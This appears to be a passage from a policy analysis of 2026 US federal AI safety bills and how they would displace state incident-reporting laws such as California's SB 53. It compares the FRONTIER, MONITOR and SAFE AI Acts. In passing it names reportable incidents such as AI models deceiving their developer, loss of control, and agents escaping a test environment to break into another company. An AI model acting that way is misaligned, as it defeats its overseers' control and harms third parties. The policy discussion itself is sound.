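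This bill was better on early warning than the laws it would have replaced. Companies would have had 72 hours to report unauthorised access to model weights, deception of the developer or loss of control, even if nobody had been hurt. The bill didn't define loss of control, but agents that escape a test environment and break into another company would be hard to exclude.

The bill was worse on state capacity. It would have sent the reports to a new office in the Commerce Department, but it gave that office no budget and no power to demand documents. It also didn't make the override of state law depend on the new federal duties. If a court had struck down the duties but kept the override, companies might not have had to report incidents to anyone.

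The July bill also dropped the whistleblower protections. Its override covered transparency, audits and incident reporting, so California's whistleblower chapter might have survived. If it had, employees could still have reported a catastrophic danger, but they would have had few violations to report because the bill would have displaced SB 53's main duties.

Proposals to override state laws continued into the autumn. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft would have combined an override with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Anthropic also circulated a draft bill that would displace some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

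In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for a strong federal minimum that left states free to go further. They cited the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" as reasons to act. But their minimum requirements were binding government standards, independent evaluations and respect for state laws. They mentioned whistleblower protections only as another issue that deserved attention, and they didn't ask for incident reporting.

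### The proposals of December 2026

By early December, three serious federal bills were under consideration, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable" in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
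|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Government must approve a model first | Government can block a dangerous model |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Not specified in the comparison | Yes |

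The SAFE AI Act has the clearest commitment to incident reporting. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists incident reporting among the duties on frontier developers, and Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The announcement doesn't set a reporting deadline, define an incident or mention whistleblower protection. The sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

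The best guide to the FRONTIER Act is its July text, which requires broad incident reporting within 72 hours and contains no whistleblower protections. The revision could have changed either. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and its central feature is approval before release. Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills on testing, standards and liability, but don't mention incident reports or whistleblowers in any of them. Senator Grassley's separate bill therefore remains the clearest federal proposal for protecting employees.

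The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, so officials would depend less on others to report problems. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the state laws would still be the main source of mandatory reports until September 2028. Passage that soon is unlikely because bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

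Even a federal law that didn't preempt state law could stop incident reports from reaching Cal OES. This could happen if Cal OES designated the federal reporting rules as an alternative to California's and companies then chose to file only with the federal government. Cal OES has some bargaining power, because it can refuse to designate a federal rule unless California gets copies of the reports.

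### What would survive an override

If Congress overrode the three laws in early 2027, the states would have little existing capacity to lose. Cal OES has a portal, one expert on a residency, and procedures it was still writing in August. New York and Illinois will have only just started building theirs.

New York's office would be the most exposed to a federal override. Fees from developers pay for it, and it could hardly keep charging them to administer duties that no longer applied. Illinois copied the fee and would have the same problem. California pays for Cal OES's work from general budgets, so it could keep its adviser, though he might be more useful in the federal office that took over.

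States could transfer case files to the federal government, but perhaps not the most valuable ones. The California and Illinois laws allow officials to send it incident reports, though California may have none to send. Neither law clearly allows them to forward internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena find this restriction confusing because those summaries may hold the information most relevant to national security, an area where they expect the federal government to lead. New York's office could share its summaries if it had collected any by the time of the transfer.

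The states' wording has the best chance of lasting. IAPP observed that the June draft would have made the states' model national, and Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model at the same harm threshold SB 53 uses. Cal OES's view that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the reporting threshold would matter much less under a federal definition like the one in the July bill, which would apply a different test.

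California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive as well, because it relies on older laws of general application, which the July bill exempted from its override. Bonta could therefore keep his most powerful tool against OpenAI, but Cal OES would lose the reports that were meant to help the state decide when to use it.
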